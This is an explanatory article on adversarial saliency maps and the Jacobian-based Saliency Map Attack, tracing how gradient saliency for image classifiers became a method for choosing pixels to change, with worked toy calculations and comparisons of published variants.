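# Adversarial saliency maps: choosing which input features to change so that a classifier predicts a target class

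## What is a saliency map, and what was it first used for?

In machine learning, a saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each part of an input affects a model's output. For an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, the map has the same height and width as the picture and is brightest at the pixels that most affect the score of a chosen class. The name goes back at least to *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995), which proposed such maps for understanding neural networks and applied them to PET scans, a kind of medical imaging. Adversarial saliency maps are based on a later version. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) built that version from the derivatives of a class score and used it to find objects in photographs.

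### A classifier with three pixels

A small classifier can illustrate these ideas with calculations simple enough to do by hand. Suppose its input is an image with three pixels, x1, x2 and x3, and its classes are the handwritten digits "one", "seven" and "four". The input features are the three pixel intensities, each between 0 (blank) and 1 (full ink). Pixel x1 lies in the upright stroke of the digit, and x2 and x3 lie in the bar of a seven.

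The classifier uses the features to compute one unnormalised score per class, called the logit and written Z. A real neural network computes its logits through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, with weights learned in training. This example instead uses three short formulas with invented weights. The image to classify has full ink in x1, none in x2 and half in x3.

| Class | Logit Z | Value at (1, 0, 0.5) | Softmax probability | Derivatives of Z with respect to x1, x2, x3 |
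|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 3·x1 − 2·x2 − 2·x3 | 2 | 0.67 | 3, −2, −2 |
| seven | x1 + 4·x2·x3 | 1 | 0.24 | 1, 2, 0 |
| four | x2 + 2·x3 − 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0, 1, 2 |

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so class k gets F_k = exp(Z_k) / (sum of exp(Z_j) over all classes j). In the example, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "one" is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, so it labels this image a "one". Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so none can rise unless another falls, but a logit can rise without any other logit falling.

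The derivative of an output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. The logit of "seven" has a derivative of 2 with respect to x2, so raising x2 by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2. A negative derivative means the output falls as the feature rises, as the logit of "one" does when ink is added to the bar. The zero in the table comes from the product 4·x2·x3. Because x2 is blank, adding ink to x3 doesn't change the logit of "seven". If x2 had full ink, the derivative with respect to x3 would be 4. So in a non-linear classifier, a derivative holds only for one image and others very close to it.

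### From weights to a map

Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on the score of a given class. They began with a linear score, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, because the magnitude of each pixel's weight is then its importance. The logit of "one" in the table is linear, with weights 3, −2 and −2, so x1 matters most in every image.

The class score of a deep network is far from linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it. This function, the first-order Taylor expansion, has the same value and slopes as the class score at that image. Its weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, taken at the image. In the example, the approximation for "seven" is x1 + 2·x2, so x3 has zero weight. On this account, a pixel's importance is the size of its weight.

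Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the derivatives for training, can compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. It starts at the class score and works back layer by layer to the input, multiplying by each layer's own derivatives, following the chain rule of calculus. Estimating the derivatives by changing one pixel at a time would take a separate run of the network for each pixel. Training uses backward passes to adjust the weights, but computing a saliency map leaves the weights fixed and uses only the derivatives at the input.

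To turn the derivatives into a picture, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each, so the map of "one" in the example is 3, 2, 2. This removes the minus signs, which showed that ink in x2 or x3 counts against "one". A colour image has three features per pixel, for red, green and blue, so they used the largest of the three absolute values as the pixel's saliency. Derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 would give a saliency of 0.9. For the maps they displayed, they also averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

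This class saliency map is still in use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches it and warns that the raw maps tend to be noisy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) includes the plain gradient of the predicted class's logit as one of its two standard methods, though it keeps the gradient's signs.

### Finding objects from labels alone

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large derivatives to lie on the object that the class names. If so, it should also be possible to use a network trained only to classify photographs to locate the object. They tested this in the 2013 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly computer vision competition. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes but not with object positions.

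The map alone was not enough to locate the whole object, because it may highlight only the most distinctive part, such as an animal's head. The method therefore took the pixels in the top 5 per cent of saliency as a sample of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30 per cent as a sample of the background's. A standard segmentation program used these samples to divide the whole image into foreground and background, and the method then drew a box around the largest connected piece of foreground. It repeated these steps for each of the five classes that the network rated highest.

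ImageNet (2013) accepted an answer if at least one of the five guesses had the right label and a box that overlapped the true one by more than 50 per cent. The saliency method failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images, while the winner, which had trained on the true boxes, failed on 29.9 per cent. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) list no other entries in this task, so the saliency method came last of two. A better comparison is with the Oxford group's own entry from the year before, which trained on object positions, used the same data, and had an error of 50.0 per cent.

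Some of the 46.4 per cent error comes from wrong labels rather than from the maps. In the classification contest, the same network's five guesses all missed the right class on 17.7 per cent of the images. If the labels in the localisation task came only from that network, the boxes account for the other 29 points or so, which is about a third of the images with a correct label. The boxes also depended on colour segmentation, and the paper reports no score for the maps without it. The result supports the modest claim that large derivatives fall on or near the object often enough to be useful.

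### An older map that kept the signs

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues credited the idea of explaining a decision by derivatives to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009). It defines the "explanation vector" of an input using the derivatives of a class probability with respect to each feature. The size of an entry gives the strength of the feature's influence, and the sign, which Baehrens and colleagues kept, shows whether raising the feature makes the class more or less probable.

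In one experiment they explained a classifier that separates handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The classifier gave only a class, not a probability, so they took derivatives of a smooth approximation that agreed with it on 98 per cent of the test images. Then they altered the digits in equal steps along the explanation vector. For some twos, the vector marked exactly the strokes that an eight has and the two lacks, and adding them produced an eight. Other twos also needed some ink removed, and some digits never changed class. They used the procedure to explain the classifier's decisions, but it can also be used to edit an image until its class changes.

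In a second experiment, Baehrens and colleagues checked the signs of the derivatives against what chemists already knew. They predicted which of 6,512 chemical compounds cause mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures, then ranked the substructures by average derivative. Nine of the ten substructures already known to cause mutations ranked near the top. They also noted that the method fails where a class probability is at its maximum, because every derivative there is zero and so the explanation vector is zero even though the features matter.

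Baehrens and colleagues differentiated probabilities, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated logits. The second group explain their choice in a different part of their paper, where they generate an image that typifies a class, such as goose or ostrich. They start from a blank image and adjust its pixels to raise the class's logit, with a penalty on extreme values. If they had tried to raise the softmax probability instead, the procedure could have done so by lowering the logits of other classes, without adding anything typical of the target class.

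Pixel x3 of the small example shows how this happens. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the logit of "seven" at exactly 1, but the probability of "seven" climbs from 0.245 to 0.272 because the logit of "one" drops from 2 to 1.8. The logit of "four" rises by 0.2, but it starts much lower, so it affects the probability less. Simonyan and colleagues also tried using the probability and found the images less striking, though they judged this by eye and report no measurement. Raising the probability by lowering other scores is unhelpful for making an image that represents a class, but it may be useful to someone who only wants to change the prediction.

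### Altering an image on purpose

Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a class they had chosen. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. The network classified altered photographs of quite different things as ostriches. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input that someone has changed, usually only a little, so that a model misclassifies it while a person would still give it the original class.

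The direction of the change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images almost unreadable, but a network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the class the model should predict, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. In the small example, filling in x2 causes a targeted misclassification from "one" to "seven". The logits become 0 for "one", 3 for "seven" and 1 for "four", and the probability of "seven" rises from 0.24 to 0.84. With only three pixels, one could fairly object that the altered image now *is* a seven. The change is adversarial only if the image is detailed enough for a person to see that the digit has stayed the same.

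An attacker who wants exact derivatives needs access to the model's weights, since backpropagation uses them. In its general definition of a white-box attack, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the attacker full knowledge of the system, including the training data, but derivatives can be computed without that data. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced adversarial saliency maps, assumes an attacker who knows the network's structure and weights but has none of its training data. Computing a saliency map to explain a model also requires access to the weights. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes that a few backward passes produce a map, given white-box access.

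There are several ways to measure how far an altered input is from the original. Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines the L0 distance as the number of coordinates at which the two inputs differ. The distortion is the L0 distance divided by the number of features. Filling in x2 changes one of the three features, so the L0 distance is 1 and the distortion is one third. An MNIST image has 784 features, so altering 8 of them is a distortion of about 1 per cent.

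L0 distance doesn't depend on the size of each change. Moving a pixel by 0.01 counts the same as taking it from blank to full ink, so an attacker who wants a small L0 distance does best to choose a few features and change each by a large amount. Simonyan and colleagues had remarked in passing that a large derivative marks the pixels where the least change has the most effect on the class score. In the example, lowering the logit of "one" by 0.3 takes a change of 0.1 in x1 but 0.15 in x2. They offered this as a second way to interpret an explanation, and as a reason to expect such pixels to lie on the object, but an attacker can also use it to choose which pixels to change. If every altered feature moves by the same amount, ranking features by derivative also ranks them by how much each change affects the score, as long as the linear approximation still describes the network reasonably well.

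## How does a map of what matters become a map of what to change?

Papernot and colleagues wanted to find the smallest change to an input that makes a network produce the output an attacker chooses. This problem is hard to solve exactly because a deep network is non-linear, so they looked for a way to rank the features and change only the highest-ranked ones. They started from the class saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, and presented their method at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in March 2016.

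A class saliency map uses only the size of one class score's derivatives, which isn't enough to choose a change. An attacker who wants the three-pixel classifier to read a "one" as a "seven" would see that the map of "one" ranks x1 highest, but without the signs couldn't tell whether to add ink there or remove it. Removing ink from x1 lowers the logit of "one", but it also lowers the logit of "seven".

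The map of the target class isn't enough either. For "seven" it is 1, 2, 0, so x1 still looks useful, but each unit of ink there adds 1 to "seven" and 3 to "one". *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows maps of this kind for incorrect target classes. They mark the pixels to which the target's logit is sensitive, but an attacker also needs to know which way to change each pixel and how the change affects every other class.

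### A two-input network that learned AND

Papernot and colleagues introduced their method on a network small enough to plot. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its two hidden neurons and one output neuron each apply the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The researchers trained it on 1,000 samples of the four cases in which each input is 0 or 1. Inputs can also take values in between, which the researchers round to the nearest whole number to decide the right answer, so the right answer for (1, 0.4) is 0.

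With one output and two inputs, there are only two derivatives. The two inputs affect the output almost symmetrically, so Papernot and colleagues plotted only the derivative with respect to the second. It is small for most possible inputs and spikes where the output switches from 0 to 1.

The paper then compares two inputs near the spike. The network's output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). The paper gives the difference between the inputs as 0.05, although the printed values differ by 0.06. Rounding could explain this, since 0.374 and 0.426 differ by 0.052 but round to 0.37 and 0.43. Using the printed values, the output rises by 0.84 over 0.06, an average slope of 14. If the output rose evenly from 0 to 1 as the second feature went from 0 to 1, the slope would be 1.

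The second input is adversarial because (1, 0.43) rounds to (1, 0), whose AND is 0, while the output of 0.95 rounds to 1. The rule switches at 0.5 but the network switches at about 0.4, so the network is wrong in the strip between them. That is unsurprising if the training samples were only the four corners of the square, as the description suggests, because the corners don't determine where the output should switch.

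Papernot and colleagues concluded that an attacker should concentrate on features with large derivatives, and that adversarial inputs are harder to find near (1, 0), where the derivatives are small, than near (1, 0.4). This holds for small changes. A large enough increase in the second input from (1, 0) would still cross the spike, but an attacker could not predict this from the derivative at (1, 0).

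### The Jacobian and the chain rule

The AND network has no competing classes. A classifier with several classes has a derivative for every pair of class and feature, and the table of all of them is the Jacobian. With one row per class and one column per feature, the Jacobian of the three-pixel classifier at (1, 0, 0.5) is:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| seven | 1 | 2 | 0 |
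| four | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A row shows how one class score responds to each feature, and the class saliency map is the absolute values of a row. A column shows how all the class scores respond to one feature. An attacker deciding whether to change x2 needs its column, which shows that adding ink there lowers the score for "one", raises the score for "seven", and raises the score for "four" half as fast as the score for "seven".

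Papernot and colleagues call the Jacobian the forward derivative to distinguish it from the derivatives that training uses. Training differentiates a cost, which measures the network's error, with respect to the weights. Stutz points out in a ShortScience summary of the paper that the forward derivative is just the regular derivative of the network with respect to its input.

The name also fits the way they derive it, working forward from the input one layer at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum s of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant, and applies an activation function f such as the sigmoid. By the chain rule, the derivative of the neuron's output h with respect to feature x_i is

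∂h/∂x_i = f′(s) × (sum over the previous layer of each weight × ∂(that neuron's output)/∂x_i).

The calculation starts at the input, where the derivative with respect to x_i is 1 for x_i itself and 0 for every other feature. Applying the formula to each layer in turn gives the derivatives of the class outputs. An attacker who has the weights knows every term. The derivation assumes that the network has no loops and that its activation functions are differentiable. Backpropagation also requires differentiable activation functions.

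A small network with invented weights shows how to calculate the Jacobian. Its hidden neurons are h1 = sigmoid(2·x1 + 4·x2 − 4) and h2 = sigmoid(8·x2 − 4·x1), and its two logits are A = 3·h1 + h2 and B = 2·h2 − 2·h1. At the input (1, 0.5), both weighted sums are 0, where the sigmoid has a slope of 0.25. The derivative of each hidden neuron with respect to x2 is this slope times the weight on x2, which is 0.25 × 4 = 1 for h1 and 0.25 × 8 = 2 for h2. The derivative of A is then 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and that of B is 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. These two numbers are the x2 column of the Jacobian. The same steps for x1 give 0.5 for A and −3 for B.

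Backpropagation computes the same numbers starting from the output. For A, it multiplies the output weights 3 and 1 by the slope to get 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying by the first layer's weights then gives 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.5 for x1 and 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 for x2, which is the row for A. Each forward calculation therefore produces one column of the Jacobian, and each backward pass produces one row. The network that Papernot and colleagues attacked has 784 features and 10 classes, so its Jacobian takes 784 forward calculations or 10 backward passes.

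### Two backward passes are enough

The standard adversarial saliency map reduces the Jacobian, which has a row for every class, to two numbers per feature. Alpha is the derivative of the target class output with respect to that feature, and beta is the sum of the derivatives of all the other class outputs. If the attacker plans to increase the feature, its score is alpha times the absolute value of beta when alpha is positive and beta is negative, and zero otherwise.

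The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. So if an attacker adds up all the class outputs and runs one backward pass from the total, the result for each feature is alpha plus beta. A second pass from the target output gives alpha alone, and subtracting it leaves beta. With "seven" as the target, the three-pixel classifier gives:

| Feature | Derivative of the target output (alpha) | Derivative of the sum of all outputs | Difference (beta) | Score for raising the feature |
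|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two passes therefore give exactly the same map as the whole Jacobian, however many classes the classifier has. Published code contains the subtraction but still computes every class gradient. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.jsma* computes each class gradient separately, then subtracts alpha from their sum to get beta. Adversarial-attacks-pytorch also runs a backward pass for every class and then adds up the rows.

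The extra passes matter when there are many classes. In *FastJSMA*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) list the separate pass for each output among the reasons why the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which changes the features the map ranks highest, is slow. They timed an untargeted version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs with the same image size but 10 and 100 classes. It took about 11.8 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 61.2 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, which has larger images and 1,000 classes, it ran out of memory.

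Gao and colleagues' faster method replaces the Jacobian with two gradients of a loss, one meant to suppress the current class and the other to promote the alternatives. It took 0.34 and 0.75 milliseconds on the two CIFAR collections, with success rates close to those of the original. Some of the time saved comes from dropping the original's search over pairs of pixels, not from avoiding the Jacobian. The method adds two rescaled gradients where the original multiplies alpha by beta, so it can rank pixels differently, although Gao and colleagues call the two formulations mathematically equivalent. For the standard map, the two exact passes already avoid a separate pass per class.

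The shortcut also works for some other maps. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) multiplies the derivative of each non-target class by that class's probability before adding them up. One backward pass computes this sum if it starts from the non-target logits, weighted by the same probabilities and added together, with the probabilities held fixed. An attacker needs the separate rows only for a score that depends on each non-target class separately, such as a rule that excludes any feature that raises any of them. That rule would exclude x2 because it raises "four", whereas the standard map accepts x2 because "one" falls by more than "four" rises.

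### In what sense the new map is a generalisation

Papernot and colleagues write that they "extend" saliency maps from visualisation to attack. The family of maps they made possible includes the older class saliency map as a special case, but the particular adversarial saliency map they used does not.

The family consists of every rule that turns a feature's column of the Jacobian into a score. The class saliency map of a greyscale image belongs to it because it takes the absolute value of the entry for one class. The standard adversarial map and the version weighted by probabilities also belong to it. Papernot and colleagues say that other maps are possible, and that the choice can greatly affect how many features an attacker has to change. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) also describes JSMA as a family of attacks.

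No choice of target turns the standard adversarial map into a class saliency map. Suppose two features both have an alpha of 2, and their betas are −1 and −5. The class saliency map of the target gives both a score of 2, while the adversarial map for raising features gives them 2 and 10. A third feature with an alpha of −2 also has a class saliency of 2, but its adversarial score is zero. The two maps are most alike for softmax probabilities, where beta always equals minus alpha. Even then, the adversarial scores are squares of alpha, and features with negative alphas score zero.

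In *The Neural Echo*, Wang, Gaa and colleagues (2026) explain the relationship with an idea from signal processing, where engineers can trace a filter's output at one point back to its inputs or trace an input at one point forward to the outputs it affects. For a differentiable network, each row of the Jacobian describes how one output depends on all the inputs, and each column describes how one input affects all the outputs. Wang and colleagues associate saliency maps with rows and adversarial attacks with columns. A class saliency map arranges the entries of one row as an image. An adversarial saliency map reduces each column to a single number and arranges those numbers as an image, so the two maps look alike but contain different information.

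### Following a loss instead

Earlier attacks on deep networks, including that of Szegedy and colleagues, used the gradient of a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from some label, so they didn't keep the classes separate. The simplest of these, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and co-authors, takes one step that moves every feature by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss's derivative with respect to that feature. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two successors. The basic iterative method repeats the step at a smaller size, and projected gradient descent does the same from a random starting point.

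Such methods usually limit the largest change to any feature, called the L-infinity distance. This limit doesn't restrict how many pixels change (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018, *Adversarial Examples*). A standard loss for a targeted attack is minus the logarithm of the target's probability. In the three-pixel classifier, the loss for "seven" falls if the attacker lowers x1 or raises x2 or x3, so the sign method changes all three pixels. The prediction becomes "seven" once each has moved by about 0.12. JSMA, by contrast, uses the adversarial saliency map to select x2 alone, which has to rise by a little over 0.25 to give the same prediction.

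The loss gradient also belongs to this family of maps. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a feature is a weighted sum of the entries in that feature's column of the Jacobian, where the weights are the derivatives of the loss with respect to each class output. Papernot and colleagues claim that the forward derivative makes their approach "much more powerful" than gradient descent, but the two approaches are closer than this suggests, and they didn't run a loss-based attack for comparison.

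The adversarial map adds a separate condition that the target class itself must rise. In a weighted sum, a fall in another class can make up for a target that doesn't rise. For example, ink in x3 makes "seven" more probable only by lowering the logit of "one". The loss gradient therefore points towards adding it, but alpha is zero for x3, so its adversarial score is zero.

An attacker can also change only a few features without the Jacobian, by ranking features by the gradient of a loss and changing just the top ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) covers recent attacks that change few pixels, and scores pixels by the gradient of the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. One of the attacks it discusses, sPGD, uses gradient steps to update both the pixel values and a mask that selects which pixels to change. In the three-pixel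 example, the margin of "one" over "seven" is 1. Raising x2 reduces it by 4 per unit, twice as fast as any change to x1 or x3, so this score also ranks x2 first.

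## Which features does the map reject, and why?

A loss gradient can favour a feature that only lowers the other classes, but the adversarial saliency map requires the target class to rise too. It enforces this by giving some features a score of zero before it ranks the rest. For an attacker who plans to increase features, Papernot and colleagues define the score of a feature as

- 0, if alpha < 0 or beta > 0
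- alpha × |beta|, otherwise.

In the increasing map, alpha is the target's derivative and beta is the sum of the other classes' derivatives. The map rejects a feature if alpha is negative, because increasing the feature would lower the target class's output, or if beta is positive, because increasing it would raise the other classes' combined output. The target has to overtake every other class, so Papernot and colleagues wanted each change to raise the target's output and lower the others' combined output.

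Six invented features show what the conditions do. The last column gives the score for lowering the feature instead of raising it.

| Feature | Alpha | Beta | Increasing map | Decreasing map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | −5 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −1 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The increasing map rejects D because increasing it raises the other classes, E because increasing it lowers the target, and F for both reasons. The map accepts A, B and C, and scores each by multiplying how fast it raises the target by how fast it lowers the other classes. A ranks highest because it has the largest product, although B raises the target faster and C lowers the other classes faster.

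The condition on beta matters more to this formula than the condition on alpha. Without the condition on alpha, E would score −4 and F would score −6, so neither could rank first while any feature had a positive score. Without the condition on beta, D would score 3 and outrank B and C, because the absolute value discards the sign of beta, which shows that the other classes are rising.

Papernot and colleagues' pseudocode computes −alpha × beta instead, which gives the same scores for A, B and C. D scores −3, which is enough to reject it, but F scores 6 and would tie with A if the code didn't also check the signs of alpha and beta.

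### The decreasing map

F is a poor feature to raise but a good one to lower. Lowering a feature slightly changes each output by minus its derivative, so lowering F raises the target at a rate of 2 and lowers the others at a total rate of 3. Replacing alpha with −alpha and beta with −beta in the increasing map gives the decreasing map, which scores a feature as

- 0, if alpha > 0 or beta < 0
- |alpha| × beta, otherwise.

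Together the two maps sort features by the signs of alpha and beta:

| | Beta negative | Beta positive |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha positive | Raise the feature (A, B, C) | Rejected by both maps (D) |
| Alpha negative | Rejected by both maps (E) | Lower the feature (F) |

Both maps reject a feature whose alpha and beta have the same sign, because any change to it moves the target and the total of the other classes in the same direction. This can exclude useful features. Raising D adds 3 to the target for every 1 it adds to all the other classes combined. With ten classes, each of the other nine gains only 0.11 on average. Even lowering E might help, since the target would gain 1 and the other classes an average of 0.44 each. The maps exclude these features because they use the total for the other classes, whereas the target has to overtake each class individually.

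If the signs of alpha and beta were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each map would accept a quarter of the features and both would reject the remaining half. Papernot and colleagues write that very few single pixels meet the conditions, so their attack takes two pixels at a time, adds their alphas together and their betas together, and applies the conditions to the two sums.

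A feature's alpha and beta can have the same sign only if the map uses logits, as theirs did. With softmax probabilities, beta equals −alpha, so every feature with a non-zero alpha passes exactly one of the two maps. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* defines the maps with softmax probabilities, but says they are too strict for single pixels because the condition on beta often fails. With probabilities, however, the beta condition never rejects a feature that the alpha condition accepts.

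### A condition on the sum of the other classes

The condition on beta applies to the sum over the other classes, but it is easy to misread as applying to each one. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) prints the formula with the sum, but explains that it ignores features positively correlated with classes other than the target, and that the chosen features decrease the probability of all the other classes. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, by Wiyatno and Xu, also describes a feature that correlates negatively with all other classes. Their later review with colleagues, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), is more accurate because it says the correlation is negative "on average".

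Requiring a negative derivative for each of the other classes would be far stricter. If the derivatives of nine other classes had independent signs, each equally likely to be positive or negative, all nine would be negative for one feature in 512. Also requiring a positive alpha would leave one in 1,024, an average of less than one pixel per MNIST image. Real derivatives are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the difference between the two rules.

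The condition applies only to the sum, so the map can accept a feature that strengthens the target's main competitor. Suppose a four-class classifier gives the source class a probability of 0.90, the target 0.08, and the other two 0.01 each. The table compares a new feature, G, with D, whose beta of 1 is now split among three classes.

| Feature | Source logit | Target logit (alpha) | Two remaining logits | Beta | Increasing map | Slope of the target's probability |
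|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 2 | 1 | −2, −2 | −2 | 2 | −0.07 |
| D | −1 | 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |

The map accepts feature G, although raising it makes the target class less probable. The source logit rises twice as fast as the target logit, and beta is negative only because the logits of two other classes fall, and those classes already had almost no probability. The map rejects feature D because raising it slightly raises the logits of two irrelevant classes, even though it would also raise the target logit and lower the source logit.

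The last column comes from the derivative of the softmax. The slope of the target's probability is that probability times alpha minus the average of all the log​it derivatives, where each class is weighted by its probability. For G the weighted average is 0.90 × 2 + 0.08 × 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.84, so the slope is 0.08 × (1 − 1.84) = −0.07. For D the average is −0.64, so the slope is 0.08 × (3 + 0.64) = 0.29.

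*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* uses the same derivative to show that the original conditions on logits don't guarantee that the target becomes more probable. Its map weights the other classes by their probabilities. The weighted beta is 1.80 − 0.04 = 1.76 for G, so this map rejects G, and −0.90 + 0.02 = −0.88 for D, so it accepts D. With weighted sums, a positive alpha and a negative beta guarantee that a small enough increase in the feature makes the target more probable.

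### Pushing the true class down

The original maps require the attacker to choose a target class and to decide in advance whether to raise or lower features. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, Rey Wiyatno and Anqi Xu proposed two variants that remove these requirements.

The non-targeted variant lowers the true class's score instead of raising a target's. It computes alpha and beta for the true class and swaps the maps. An attacker who increases feature values uses the decreasing map, because it selects features with a negative alpha and a positive beta. Increasing such a feature lowers the true class's score and raises the combined score of the other classes. An attacker who decreases feature values uses the increasing map. The attack stops as soon as the classifier predicts any class other than the true one.

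For the three-pixel classifier introduced earlier, whose input was a "one", the logits give these values for the true class:

| Feature | Alpha for "one" | Beta for "one" | Decreasing map |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| x3 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

The non-targeted attack therefore adds ink to x2, the same pixel the targeted attack chose for "seven", without the attacker having to name "seven". The rule is simpler with softmax probabilities because the score becomes the square of alpha, so the attack picks the feature that lowers the probability of the true class fastest.

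### Considering every class and both directions

The maximal variant calculates −alpha × beta for every class, including the true one, and takes the highest score. If that score belongs to a class other than the true one, the attack raises the chosen features when alpha is positive and lowers them when it is negative. If it belongs to the true class, the attack does the opposite. Feature F, which the increasing map discards, would score 6, and the attack would lower it if F's alpha and beta belonged to a wrong class.

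An attack that can change pixels in both directions may raise a pixel in one step and lower it in the next. The algorithm therefore records the direction of each pixel's last change and removes the pixel from the search if a later change reverses it. It also removes pixels that reach the limits of their range.

This variant has no separate sign checks, but the version of the algorithm printed by Wiyatno and colleagues still rejects any candidate whose alpha and beta have the same sign. It accepts a candidate only if −alpha × beta is greater than the best score so far, which starts at zero, and a candidate with matching signs gets a negative score. Wiyatno and Xu's statement that the variant no longer enforces the conditions of either map is therefore true only of the separate sign checks. Alpha and beta can have the same sign when the map uses logits, but never when it uses softmax probabilities,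 as in Wiyatno and Xu's main experiments.

Pixel x1 of the three-pixel classifier is an example. Its score is −3 for "one" (alpha is 3 and beta is 1), −3 for "seven" and 0 for "four", so the maximal rule can't select x1 on its own. But removing just over half its ink changes the prediction from "one" to "seven", because the logit of "one" falls three times as fast as the logit of "seven".

Gao and colleagues' faster non-targeted method has no such sign test. If changing a pixel helps according to one of its two gradients but hurts according to the other, the gradients partly cancel instead of setting the pixel's score to zero. A threshold then filters out pixels with little effect. Gao and colleagues also multiply the suppression gradient by the number of classes, so a strong effect on the current class can outweigh an unhelpful effect on the others.

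### How the variants compared

Wiyatno and Xu tested the original attack and both variants on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10. Their classifiers labelled 99.53, 92.38 and 84.53 per cent of the respective test images correctly, and they attacked all of those images. Every attack changed two pixels at a time by the full range of intensity, with no limit on the number of steps. At least 99.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded in every case, so the useful comparison is the average number of changes, or L0 distance:

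| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, raising pixels | 16.9 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| Targeted, lowering pixels | 18.5 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| Non-targeted, raising pixels | 17.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Non-targeted, lowering pixels | 19.7 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| Maximal | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

For each image, Wiyatno and Xu counted only the target class that the attack reached in the fewest steps, so the targeted rows describe the easiest target rather than a typical one. An attacker would have to try all nine wrong classes to find that target, whereas the non-targeted attack runs once. The non-targeted attack needed only 0.7 to 3.0 more changes than the targeted attack in the same direction.

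The maximal attack needed 2.0 fewer changes than the attack on the easiest target on MNIST, but 1.7 more on Fashion-MNIST and 2.4 more on CIFAR-10. Wiyatno and Xu concluded that it inherits the performance benefits of the other variants, which overstates these results. Considering more options at each step doesn't guarantee a shorter attack, because the highest score may be for different classes at different steps, whereas a targeted attack uses all its changes on one class.

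The maximal attack did better in a second test, in which each step changed a pixel by 0.1 and no pixel could move more than 0.5 from its original value. It averaged 31.5, 30.3 and 23.3 changes on the three collections, compared with 41.6, 30.4 and 23.6 for the targeted attack that raised pixels. But it succeeded slightly less often, on 98.2, 99.5 and 98.4 per cent of images against 99.9 or 100 per cent. If the averages leave out failed attacks, some of the advantage may come from excluding the hardest images. The 0.5 limit most hurt the non-targeted attack that lowered pixels, whose success rate on MNIST fell to 54.2 per cent.

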